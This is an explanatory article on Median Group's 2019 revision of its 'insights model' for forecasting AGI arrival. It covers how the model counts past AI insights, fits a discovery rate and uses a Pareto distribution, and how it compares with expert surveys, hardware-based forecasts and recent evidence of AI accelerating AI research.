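# "Revisiting the Insights Model": Median Group's 2019 AI timeline forecast and how it has been assessed

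## The 2018 model and its 2019 revision

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work humans can, will arrive. A timeline usually gives a probability for each year, and people compare timelines by their median dates. The median date is the year by which a forecast gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. It can be far from the modal year, the year when arrival is most likely. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an account by the forecasting group AI Futures Project of its own changing estimates, reports the two separately.

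Published AI timelines differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the central estimates of prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing trends in the 2030s. The latest large expert survey it covers gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", 13 years earlier than the date from the previous survey, conducted only a year before. The experts gave 2116 for the full automation of labor. Some of this spread comes from differing definitions, since full automation requires employers to adopt the technology as well as researchers to invent it.

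In 2018 Median Group, a small research group in Berkeley, California, built the insights model to forecast AI timelines. The model measures how quickly the advances in understanding that AI has drawn on so far arrived, and estimates how long it would take to find whatever AGI still requires if discovery continued at that pace. Median Group released a revised version, "Revisiting the Insights Model", in 2019.

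### Median Group

Jessica Taylor, Bryce Hidysmith, Jack Gallagher, Ben Hoffman, Colleen McKenzie and Baeo Maltinsky founded Median Group in 2018 to study global catastrophic risks. Its researchers came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the hedge fund Numerai and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the mathematics of safe AI. Besides AI timelines, the group's early projects included forest fires and the effects of climate change on geopolitics. It spent little or nothing in 2018 and 2019, so the insights model was probably close to volunteer work. For 2020, it planned a budget of a little over $170,000.

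Taylor is listed as first author on both versions and worked on each with colleagues, including Hidysmith on the 2018 model.

Median Group's members were also presented with a scenario in which AGI would come soon through deep reinforcement learning, a method that trains a neural network by trial and error. The scenario surprised them, so Maltinsky and colleagues built a rough numerical model to check it. They concluded that the method was not a credible route to AGI in the near term, though the answer depended in part on a guess at how much harder real life is than the board game Go. Taylor separately published a 2019 essay, "The AI Timelines Scam", which was not an official Median Group piece. It argued that people have incentives to exaggerate how near AGI is: funders reward grand ambitions, and those who expect AGI soon often also argue for secrecy, which makes their reasoning hard for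 outsiders to check. Outsiders can check the insights model, because its inputs are a list that anyone can dispute line by line and a number that users can set for themselves.

### From a list to a date

Median Group first listed major technical insights from the history of AI and recorded who had discovered each one. *More Insight Timelines*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes with some surprise that the 2018 list goes back to China's Han Dynasty, which ended in AD 220.

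The model then counts how many insights had accumulated by each year and fits a straight line to the count from 1945 onward, a period over which the group found the pace roughly constant. The slope of the line is the number of new insights per year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that later reviewed the model, the fit uses only discoveries judged at least as significant as the LSTM (long short-term memory), a 1990s neural network design that can retain information over long sequences.

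The third step puts a probability distribution on the total number of insights that AGI needs. The list of past discoveries contains no information about how many are left, so the user either enters a personal estimate of the fraction of necessary insights already found or uses a Pareto distribution. The Pareto distribution favors smaller totals but leaves significant probability on very large ones.

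Last, the model converts each possible total into a waiting time by subtracting the insights already found and dividing the remainder by the yearly rate. Each waiting time has the same probability as the total it came from. The chance that AGI has arrived by a given year is the sum of the probabilities of all the waiting times that end before that year.

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose the list held 100 insights and two new ones arrived each year.

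| Share found | Total needed | Still to find | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 25 | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 years |

The wait varies by a factor of 36 across the rows, even though the list and the rate are the same in each. A user who thought the three rows equally likely would get a one-in-three chance of AGI within 12.5 years and a two-in-three chance within 50, with no further increase for four centuries. The median wait would be 50 years and the average about 171. If the bottom row were changed from 10% to 1%, the average would rise to nearly 1,700 years, but the median would still be 50, because it depends on how probable the distant outcomes are and hardly at all on how distant they are.

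Epoch AI lists the model as giving a 4% chance of AGI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100, even though its median date is beyond the year 3000. (Some of the figures in Epoch AI's tables are its own interpolations.) Under a Pareto distribution, a smaller total number of required insights is always more likely than a larger one. If insights are discovered at a constant rate, the most likely single year for AGI is therefore always the next one, despite the distant median.

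### Insights without compute

The model is based on the assumption that progress in AI depends on accumulating insights. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that linked to the revision, quotes this assumption from the 2019 page, which defines an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves what AI can do "without increase in resources expended". A method that gets better results from the same hardware can therefore qualify, but running a known method on a larger machine doesn't, even if the results are impressive.

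The filter is meant to separate technological advance from compute, the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Median Group accepted that both make AI more capable. It counted only insights because it reasoned that compute is expensive and finite, so allocating it well would not keep improving AI's problem-solving indefinitely. The group allowed for one exception, a paradigm-shifting improvement in computing itself.

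This argument gives good reason to expect growth in compute to slow at some point, since budgets are limited, but it does not show that the slowdown will come before AGI. If existing methods plus a very large but affordable amount of compute were enough, no insights would remain to be found, and the date would depend on hardware prices and investment, which the model does not include. A user could approximate this view by setting the share of insights already found close to 100%, but the model would then return a date close to the present regardless of hardware prices. Models that forecast from compute, by contrast, track spending and processing power closely but have more trouble accounting for discoveries that have not yet been made.

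Insights are also harder to separate from hardware than the definition suggests. Researchers test ideas by running them, so more compute lets them run more tests and may well speed up the discovery of insights. A method can also look minor on the machines of its own decade and turn out to be important on machines a thousand times faster, so whether it counts as a major insight depends partly on when someone compiles the list. Counting insights is still worthwhile, but a rate measured since 1945 already includes the help that discovery got from 70 years of improving computers, and projecting that rate forward implicitly assumes that computers will continue to help to a similar degree.

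### What changed in 2019

Median Group published the revision on its website, on a separate page from the 2018 version. The changes to the model are poorly documented. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model* links to both pages and quotes the founding assumption, but lists no changes. Epoch AI describes the insight-based model without distinguishing the two versions.

The 2018 model already had the list of insights, the finding that insights came at a roughly constant rate, and the Pareto distribution for the number required. Users entered a guess at the percentage of AI discoveries made so far, and an interactive page calculated the time remaining. The 2019 version improved on this model but kept its general method and interactive format.

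It is unclear whether the revision added insights, dropped some or graded them differently. The most interesting possible change is the LSTM threshold, because such a cutoff would shorten the list and lower the measured rate, but it could equally have been in the 2018 model. It is also unclear whether the parameters changed, because no account gives the Pareto distribution's settings for both years.

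There is also no documented change in the conclusions. Epoch AI does not label its probabilities by version, and there is no matching set for the other version, so they cannot show whether the revision moved the forecast for AGI earlier or later. The safest reading is that the 2018 and 2019 versions are two editions of one model, with the same four steps.

In the 2018 edition, Median Group described the calculator's output as the time until AI research as a whole is complete, and users entered the percentage of all AI discoveries made so far. AGI may need only some of those discoveries. If so, a user who answered the question as worded would have got a date later than the arrival of AGI, possibly much later. Treating the percentage as a share of the insights that AGI requires avoids this problem. Epoch AI describes the input this way, as the fraction of the insights necessary for AI that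 researchers have achieved so far.

### The first response

The revision drew little discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about using evidence to do the most good, where a post about it received one comment. The post, *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, notes that the model assumes AGI will need new theoretical breakthroughs and agrees with that assumption.

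The commenter described building a legible model of something that matters for the long-term future, and finding some way to ground it in evidence, as "among the most marginally valuable things we can do". But the commenter had not yet looked at this model in detail and offered no view on its predictions.

*More Insight Timelines* also called the list itself impressive and wanted a similar one for AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. With some judgments about relative importance, such a list could help people forecast progress in alignment and see how much of it came from academia. *More Insight Timelines* also suggested collecting other kinds of breakthroughs, such as engineering records and new art styles, to help answer broad questions like whether ideas are getting harder to find. These uses don't require a distribution over the insights still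 missing or a date for AGI, but they do require weights, because a plain count treats a small refinement the same as the founding of a field.

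## Listing insights and measuring their rate

Median Group's LSTM threshold partly substitutes for weighting insights by importance. It keeps small refinements out of the measured rate, but every insight above the threshold counts equally.

### What the threshold admits

An LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary from each step to the next. Training sends an error signal back through those steps. In earlier designs the signal tended to shrink at every step, so the network could hardly learn that a word depended on another 50 places earlier. *Timeline of Major Events*, an online chronology of AI, credits Hochreiter and Schmidhuber with solving this "vanishing-gradient problem" in 1997. Their design adds memory cells, with gates that control what enters and leaves, and the signal can pass through these cells over many steps without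 fading.

Using one design as the standard leaves a lot to judgment. The chronology includes four other new methods from the eight years before the LSTM. Q-learning (1989) learns by trial and error what each action is worth, and the simple recurrent network (1990) is an ancestor of the LSTM. Support vector machines (1995) sort data into classes by finding the widest gap between them, and bagging (1995) averages many models trained on random samples of the same data. A strict judge might count only Q-learning and support vector machines alongside the LSTM, while a generous one might count all five, making the rate for those years two-thirds higher. The judgment also depends on when it is made. Support vector machines were among the leading methods around 2000 but play little part in today's language models.

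The straight line is weaker evidence of a constant rate than it looks, because Median Group fitted it to the cumulative count. That count can only go up, and a straight line fits most steadily rising curves fairly well. If researchers had found one insight a year for 37 years and then three a year for the next 37, the best-fitting line would still explain about 94% of the variation in the cumulative count. Its slope would be two insights a year, a third below the current rate. Counting the insights in each decade separately would show the change clearly.

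### Splitting, merging and hindsight

The transformer shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one insight. A team at Google introduced this neural network design in 2017, and it now underlies most language models. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network draw directly on any other word in a passage and learn how much weight to give each one. Researchers had already added attention to translation systems in 2014. Two other components of the transformer also came from earlier work. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output, which keeps very deep networks trainable, and normalization keeps the numbers passing between layers in a steady range. Someone compiling a list of insights could enter the transformer once, under 2017, enter only the three components under their own dates and treat the transformer as a recombination, or enter all four.

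Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured the effect of some of these parts by changing one component at a time in small language models and recording how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7. The parts' effects overlap, so a list that credits each part with its full separate effect counts some of the progress twice.

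Much of this ambiguity cancels out in the forecast. Let F be the number of insights found so far, r the number found each year and s the share found. The total needed is F/s, which gives:

wait = (F / r) × (1 − s) / s

Dividing each insight into three smaller ones triples both F and r, so the wait stays the same. With the invented figures used earlier (100 insights, two a year, half of the total found), the longer list would have 300 insights, found at six a year, and the remaining 300 would still take 50 years. Merging insights doesn't change the wait either. Nor does a stricter significance threshold, provided it removes the same proportion of F and of r. Insights can also differ in importance without affecting the estimate if the mix of large and small ones stays the same in the future as in the past.

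The cancellation only works for users who estimate progress as a share of the needed insights. A user who believes that AGI needs 40 more major insights has a certain size of insight in mind. If the list splits the same progress into three times as many insights, the model's answer will be a third as long as it should be.

If the list treats some periods differently from others, the resulting errors don't cancel out. Entries from before 1945 add to the number found, if the model counts them, but don't affect the slope of a line that starts in 1945. Adding 20 pieces of older mathematics to the invented list would lengthen the 50-year wait to 60 years without any change in AI. The list's Han Dynasty entry is presumably the procedure for solving simultaneous equations that Western textbooks call Gaussian elimination. The reason for including that but not, for example, the invention of written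 numbers is unclear.

The list is less reliable for recent years because an insight's importance can take years to become clear. Engineers didn't use LSTMs widely until the 2010s, so a list compiled in 2000 might well have left them out, and a list compiled in 2019 probably missed some important work from 2015. Such omissions make recent progress look slower than it was and could hide an acceleration. But people who work in a field know its recent history best and may split it into more separate insights, which would raise the recent count. I expect the first bias to be larger for a list with a high threshold for importance, but nobody has measured either.

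Dead ends are less of a problem, because the yearly rate already includes the many years researchers have spent since 1945 on ideas that led nowhere. But a list built around named methods will miss a growing part of what people contribute if *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* (2026) is right. The paper organizes the history of AI around changing ideas of what intelligence is, rather than treating it, as most accounts do, as a long preamble to a revolution that began around 2012. On this reading, human contributions don't shrink as systems learn more but move, mostly to places "our instruments do not record".

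### A constant rate in a growing field

Epoch AI gives two reasons to doubt that the rate of insights is constant. Researchers may have already picked the "low-hanging fruit", in which case later insights will take longer and the model's dates are too early. More investment and more effective research could instead speed up discovery, which would make the dates too late.

Both effects may have operated since 1945 and roughly offset each other. AI research has grown from almost nothing into a large industry, so a constant number of insights per year means that the average researcher now finds far fewer. If the workforce had doubled every ten years for 70 years, it would have grown 128-fold, and the average researcher would be finding 1/128 as many insights per year as at the start.

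A fall of that kind has precedents. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, compared research effort with results in several fields. The density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady pace, but each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The paper measured percentage growth, while Median Group counted discoveries. The two measures are comparable if each insight improves AI by a similar percentage, in which case a constant number of insights per year produces exponential progress.

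The constant rate may also result from how the list was compiled. People who compile histories tend to look for the landmarks of each period, so they may hold insights from the 1950s to a lower standard than those from the 2010s. Such a list would show a roughly constant rate however fast the field was moving. The fixed LSTM threshold prevents this only if the judges applied it equally strictly to every decade.

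If growth in the workforce did keep the rate up, projecting the rate forward assumes that the growth will continue. The table below uses the invented rate of two insights a year and a workforce that has doubled every ten years. For the rate to have stayed constant, each researcher's productivity must have halved with every 20 insights found. In the third column, the workforce stops growing while insights keep getting harder to find at that pace. In the last column, the workforce keeps doubling but insights stop getting harder to find, so the rate doubles every ten years.

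| Still to find | Constant rate | Workforce stops growing | Insights stop getting harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 years | 20 years | 9 years |
| 100 | 50 years | 447 years | 22 years |
| 900 | 450 years | effectively never | 50 years |

If the workforce stops growing, the next 20 insights take about 14 years, the 20 after that take 29, and each further 20 takes twice as long as the last. The assumption about the rate therefore matters about as much as the share of insights already found, which the model does let users set. It matters most for distant dates, because no workforce can double every decade for a thousand years. A median date beyond the year 3000 therefore can't depend on the same balance between workforce growth and rising difficulty that produced the rate since 1945.

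### Insights that depend on scale

The model also treats insights as separable from compute, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues tested experimentally. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with small models accounted for less than a factor of 100, so they trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to see whether the efficiency gains grew with scale.

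The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the compute levels of 2017, the estimated advantage was about 77-fold. The advantage grows because the two designs improve at different rates as compute increases. If C is compute, and the avoidable part of the error falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the LSTM and C^(−q) for the transformer, the transformer's advantage is proportional to C^(1 − p/q), which grows with compute when q is larger than p and stays constant when they are equal. The gains from the other changes tested, such as newer forms of normalization, grew little or not at all with compute.

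This undermines the idea that an insight has a fixed size. The transformer improved efficiency much more in 2023 than in 2017 because developers were running it with far more compute. Compute budgets for notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, so measured efficiency could have kept rising for years without any new discovery.

Another large gain came from an insight about how to allocate compute. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule, known as Kaplan scaling, for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. A 2022 rule from DeepMind, known as Chinchilla scaling, gave data a larger share. The two rules perform similarly at the scales used to test Kaplan scaling but diverge at larger ones, so the correction had little value until budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at 3.7-fold, compared with 352-fold for the move from the LSTM to the transformer.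 The size of the gain fits Median Group's earlier argument that allocating compute well would not be enough to sustain progress.

Together these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale so that every doubling counts equally. That supports Median Group's premise that ideas matter, since compute alone would not have produced these gains. But it is a problem for a forecast that counts every insight equally. If progress depends on a few very large insights, the forecast needs the rate of those, and two are too few to measure it. Two events in a period are statistically compatible with a long-run average of anything from about a quarter of an event to seven per period. The evidence is also limited because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, the gains at 2023 scale are extrapolations,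 and efficiency in training language models is only one part of progress toward AGI.

### AI as a researcher

The rate since 1945 reflects discoveries made by people, but AI now does some of the research. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two later forecasting models, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, that estimate how much sooner AGI would arrive if AI research were automated. The insights model doesn't include this feedback, so its dates don't change when AI speeds up research.

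The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave it unusual access. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025 (range about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speedup. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from the same assessment that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed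 much.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment covers only one company, and it measures capabilities, which can improve through faster engineering without new insights of the kind Median Group counted. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several public measures as well, beginning around the release of reasoning models in 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

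Finding a major insight is mostly work of the hard-to-verify kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models, which score each task's difficulty by how long people took to finish it. On METR's original tasks, the length of the tasks the best models could complete doubled every four months. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities kept improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

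If judgment remains the slow step, AI can speed up insights only so much. If choosing what to work on takes half the time behind each insight, then even if AI reduced all the other work to nothing, the rate would only double, and the 50-year wait in the invented example would fall to 25. If models also learn to choose research directions, that limit disappears, and a rate measured from human researchers since 1945 would be of very little use for forecasting.

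## Extending the count with a Pareto distribution

Median Group's Pareto distribution over the total number of insights, combined with the straight-line rate, reduces the whole forecast to one short formula.

### From insights to years

Let N be the total number of insights that AGI needs. A Pareto distribution has a minimum value, k, and a tail exponent, α, which sets how quickly large totals become unlikely. The chance that N exceeds a number x larger than k is (k/x)^α. Doubling x halves that chance when α = 1, but x has to quadruple to halve it when α = 0.5.

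Now suppose researchers have found n insights and AGI has not arrived, so N must be larger than n. The chance that N is also larger than n + m, where m is some number of further insights, is:

P(N > n + m | N > n) = (k/(n + m))^α ÷ (k/n)^α = (n/(n + m))^α

The minimum k has dropped out. Subtracting from one gives the chance that m more insights will be enough:

P(N ≤ n + m | N > n) = 1 − (n/(n + m))^α

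With 100 insights found and α = 1, ten more have a 9% chance of being enough and 100 more have a 50% chance.

The same belief can take the form of a distribution over the share found, n/N. The share is at most f exactly when N is at least n/f, and the formula above then gives:

P(share ≤ f) = f^α

With α = 1, the share of the insights needed for AGI that researchers have already found is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. A smaller α makes low shares more likely. At α = 0.22, the median share is about 4%, and there is a 36% chance that the share is below 1%. Using the Pareto distribution instead of a personal estimate of the share therefore means that α determines the estimate.

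To get from insights to years, suppose discovery has run at a steady r insights a year for T years. Then n = rT, and another t years will add m = rt. The rate cancels:

P(AGI within t years) = 1 − (T/(T + t))^α

If a field makes discoveries twice as fast, its list of past discoveries is twice as long, and under the Pareto distribution the expected number remaining also doubles. The speed of past discovery therefore doesn't affect the forecast dates, although a future change in speed would.

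T is 73 if the count starts in 1945 and the forecast starts in 2018. Including insights from before 1945 increases T, because T in the formula is n/r, the time it would take to produce the entire list at the post-1945 pace. In the earlier example, the 20 older entries would raise T to 83.

Users can convert their own distribution into a timeline because the model predicts AGI within t years if the share of insights already found is at least T/(T + t). Counting from 2018, that share must be at least 86% for AGI by 2030, 70% by 2050 and 47% by 2100. Someone who saw a 30% chance that researchers had already found at least 70% of the insights would therefore get a 30% chance of AGI by 2050, however they spread the remaining probability over lower shares.

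### Reconstructing the published figures

The table applies the formula from 2018 with T = 73.

| α | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 10% date | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (reconstruction) | 3% | 8% | 15% | 2063 | about 3650 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 17% | 31% | 2035 | 2237 |
| 1 | 14% | 30% | 53% | 2026 | 2091 |
| 2 | 26% | 52% | 78% | 2022 | 2048 |
| Epoch AI's figures for the model | 4% | 8% | 15% | 2060 | after 3000 |

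The value 0.22 is the α that comes close to the last row, not a published parameter. Epoch AI does not state which settings produced its figures, and its interpolated values come from a gamma distribution, which has a much thinner tail than a Pareto.

The match is not exact, because with T = 73 the 4% for 2030 requires an α of at least 0.23 and the 15% for 2100 requires one of at most 0.22. Interpolation could easily account for a gap that small. Other settings also come close. T = 100 and α = 0.28 give 3%, 7% and 15%, with a median date near 3100, and T would be about 100 if the list had enough entries from before 1945. If the model used a Pareto distribution at all, α must have been well below 1, because at α = 1 the chance of AGI by 2100 is more than three times what Epoch AI reports.

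The median date is also far more sensitive to T than the chance of AGI by nearer dates is. Raising T from 73 to 83 at α = 0.22 moves the median more than 200 years later but lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 only from 15% to 14%.

### Choosing the distribution

The main argument for a Pareto distribution is that it assumes no typical size for N. A bell curve needs a center, and nobody has a good reason to place it at 200 insights rather than 20,000. Under a Pareto, the chance that the total is more than double the number found so far is the same whether that number is ten or ten thousand.

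Lindy's law is a similar assumption about technologies, that the longer one has been around, the longer its expected remaining life. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) proves that if expected remaining life is always a fixed multiple of present age, lifetimes must follow a power law, the family to which the Pareto belongs. If a forecaster always expects the number of insights still to be found to be *a* times the number already found, then α = 1 + 1/*a*. Expecting as many again gives α = 2, and expecting ten times as many gives α = 1.1. However large *a* is, α stays above 1, so this argument supports the Pareto shape but not a value like 0.22.

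With α = 1, the insights model is equivalent to a well-known rule that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993 for predicting how much longer something will last. Under Gott's rule, the chance that something continues for at least Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). Gott applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. In the insights model, the present age is the number of years that AI research has gone on without producing AGI.

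Gott argued that an observer has no reason to think the present is a special moment, so every fraction of the total lifetime is equally likely to have passed. That reasoning would justify a uniform distribution over the share found, but Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that it holds only for an observer who doesn't know how old the thing is. Once the observer learns its age, the prediction depends entirely on how plausible each total duration seemed beforehand, after ruling out totals shorter than its current age. Only a Pareto starting distribution with α = 1 then yields Gott's rule. Assuming that 2018 was an ordinary year in the history of AI is therefore not enough to justify any value of α, and a forecaster also needs a belief about N.

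Caves accepts the rule for phenomena with "no identifiable time scales". AGI is a reasonable candidate, since there are no finished AGI projects to show how many insights one usually takes.

The data do little to constrain α. The only observation is that the first n insights weren't enough, and under a Pareto the probability of that is (k/n)^α. This probability rises as α falls, so the evidence always favors a smaller α, however small α already is. The strength of that preference depends on the minimum k, which is also a guess. If 100 insights have not been enough, that outcome is 36 times as likely under α = 0.22 as under α = 1 when the minimum is one insight, but only 1.7 times as likely when the minimum is 50. Epoch AI lists the Pareto parameters among the model's main sensitivities, and in the table, moving α from 0.22 to 1 changes the forecast for 2100 from unlikely to slightly better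 than even.

When α is 1 or less, the mean of the distribution and the expected wait for AGI are both infinite. The model can still produce the probability of AGI by a given date, which is all it needs to do. But the infinite mean reflects how much probability the distribution gives to extreme totals. At α = 0.22, there is a 22% chance that AGI needs more than a thousand times the insights found so far, and a 34% chance that it takes more than 10,000 years.

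Ruling out totals above a thousand times the present count makes the mean finite. It also brings the median date forward by about a thousand years, to around 2640, but raises the chance of AGI by 2100 only from 15% to 20%. Without that limit, therefore, the median falls after 3000 mostly because of totals that few people would defend, and the figures for this century deserve more attention.

The most important practical objection is that the Pareto distribution ignores what current AI systems can do. In an earlier critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves complains that Gott "dismisses the entire process of assembling and organizing information about a phenomenon". The later paper, which has almost the same title, gives a good example. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had not won the World Series since 1917, and got a 10% chance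 that they would win it by 2005. Assuming instead that they were as likely to win each year as any other team gave 26%, and they won in 2005. One win proves little, but the number of teams was clearly relevant and the rule did not use it.

The insights model has the same limitation, because it counts the last eight years of rapid progress in AI only as eight more years without AGI. Each further year without AGI moves the median date two years later at α = 1 and 23 years later at α = 0.22. Assuming AGI has still not arrived in 2026, T is now 81, and the median moves from 2091 to 2107 at α = 1 and from about 3650 to about 3840 at α = 0.22.

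Users who think current systems are informative can replace the Pareto with their own distribution for the share of insights found. The Pareto is then useful mainly as a check on their judgment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* defends a different outside-view model in a similar way, as more useful for checking inside-view models, whose errors may be correlated, than for its specific outputs. That is a fair defense of the insights model too, but α is chosen so loosely that the Pareto gives little reason to override a user's own estimate.

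### A few insights or many

Knowledge of the field can change the shape of a forecast as well as its dates. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), starts from a premise close to Median Group's, that people will first make AGI by combining a set of significant ideas about intelligence, and that they probably don't have all of them yet. These are large ideas, such as search, probability distributions and gradient descent (improving a network by many small corrections). Many of them have to come in sequence, so adding researchers speeds things up only a little.

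Benson-Tilsen has no estimate of how many insights are missing and gives only rough guesses at dates: a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years, another 40–45% over the following 45, a median around 2075 and a long tail after that. A Pareto distribution with an α of about 1.36 matches the median, but it gives a 15–21% chance of AGI in the first 10 to 15 years, at least twice Benson-Tilsen's estimate. Under a Pareto distribution, the next insight is always the one most likely to complete the set, but someone who has looked at the field and concluded that several ideas are missing will think AGI less likely in the next few years than in the decades after.

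Benson-Tilsen suggests modeling this with a mixture of Erlang distributions, adjusted for the number of people doing original research. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a fixed number of random events that arrive at a steady average rate, and the mixture covers uncertainty about that number. If four ideas are missing and one arrives every 15 years on average, the wait averages 60 years with a standard deviation of 30. For 100 smaller insights arriving at two a year, it averages 50 years with a standard deviation of only 5. Median Group's model converts each number of missing insights into an exact number of years, so it leaves out this random variation. The omission matters little if the missing insights are many and small, but a good deal if they are few and large.

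The main disagreement in a July 2025 debate on the forum LessWrong was over how many insights are missing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Benson-Tilsen argues that a very strong mind needs a lot of algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through a long and rich search but people mostly haven't found. Benson-Tilsen's evidence is that the AI systems of the time did poorly on truly novel tasks and needed far more data than people to learn the same thing.

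Abram Demski took the other side of the debate, putting the chance of rapidly self-improving general AI by 2029 at around 50%. He largely accepted the list of shortcomings but expected AI companies to fix them one at a time. They had already changed their methods twice when simple scaling fell short, first by training models on human ratings of their answers and then by training them to reason step by step on problems with checkable solutions. The models' heavy need for data also looked fixable. In the BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, models with modified designs had matched GPT-2, a 2019 language model, after training on about as much text as a person learns from.

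An audience member, Mateusz, objected that each fix exposes another flaw, so Demski should expect more flaws that nobody has named yet. Demski replied that capabilities researchers can fail repeatedly and keep trying. He added that people don't have to fix everything themselves, because once AI can do enough of the research, it can find the remaining fixes.

The second reply undercuts the insights model more than a low estimate of N would. It replaces the number of insights AGI needs with the number people must find before AI takes over the search, which could be much smaller. The acceleration METR reported at Anthropic in October 2026 is consistent with Demski's view, but it doesn't establish that AI can supply ideas as big as the ones Benson-Tilsen has in mind.

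The discussion after the debate also raised the possibility that AGI is either very few insights away or very many, with little in between. The yearly chance of AGI would then be high for a few years and fall steeply if AGI had not arrived. Benson-Tilsen disagreed, arguing that the chance should fall gradually because an insight can take longer than expected to put to use, or can turn out to need several smaller innovations. A steep fall would make sense only for someone with a specific method that ought to work, and only if its failure would count against all similar methods.

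Users of the insights model can represent the two-peaked view by supplying their own distribution. If they assign a 50% chance that researchers had found 90% of the insights by 2018, and a 50% chance that they had found 10%, the model gives a 50% chance of AGI by about 2026 and no further increase until 2675. The Pareto distribution also allows for both very few and very many missing insights, but it assigns probability to the numbers in between as well. At α = 1, the yearly chance of AGI, given that it hasn't yet arrived, starts at about 1.4% in 2018 and declines smoothly to about 0.6% by 2100.

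## The model beside other forecasts, and what reviewers made of it

Users of the insights model have to choose a value for the share of insights already found or for α, and that choice can move the median date by more than a thousand years. Other forecasters of the period had equally little direct evidence about how far away AGI was, and relied on expert opinion, comparisons with the brain, or the record of other ambitious research projects.

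### Experts, hardware and the brain

In 2016 a team that included researchers from AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies how advanced AI might develop, contacted 1,634 authors of machine learning papers, and 352 of them answered. The team asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of this within 45 years, or by about 2061.

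AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2022, with 738 respondents. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* gives the new median wait as 37 years, down about eight years. Because the surveys were six years apart, the forecast date moved only about two years earlier, from about 2061 to 2059.

Survey respondents can consider how well current systems work, which the Pareto version of the insights model leaves out. But they don't have to explain their answers, so critics can't check their reasoning for errors. Both surveys had response rates below 25%, and Epoch AI points out that the results could be biased if researchers who expect AGI soon are more likely to respond.

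AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) forecast something narrower: when hardware would match the brain's processing power at the price of human labor. It put the brain at roughly 1 to 34 × 10^16 arithmetic operations a second. A person paid $100 an hour costs about $2.6 million over the three years that a computer typically lasts, so hardware would be competitive at 4 to 130 billion operations a second per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 managed 0.3 to 30 billion. If H is the required performance per dollar, C the current performance and R the factor by which it grows each year, then:

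years remaining = log(H/C) / log(R)

At the slowest growth rate considered, 16% a year, the answer ranges from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. Using full distributions instead of endpoints, AI Impacts estimated, with little confidence, a 30% chance that such hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040 and a 25% chance that it would come later.

If hardware mattered far more than software, AGI should arrive at about the same time as this hardware, and might have arrived already. AI Impacts therefore treated the absence of AGI as some evidence that hardware doesn't matter that much more than software. This only slightly strengthens Median Group's case for counting insights, because by the same estimate there was a 70% chance that the hardware wasn't yet good enough.

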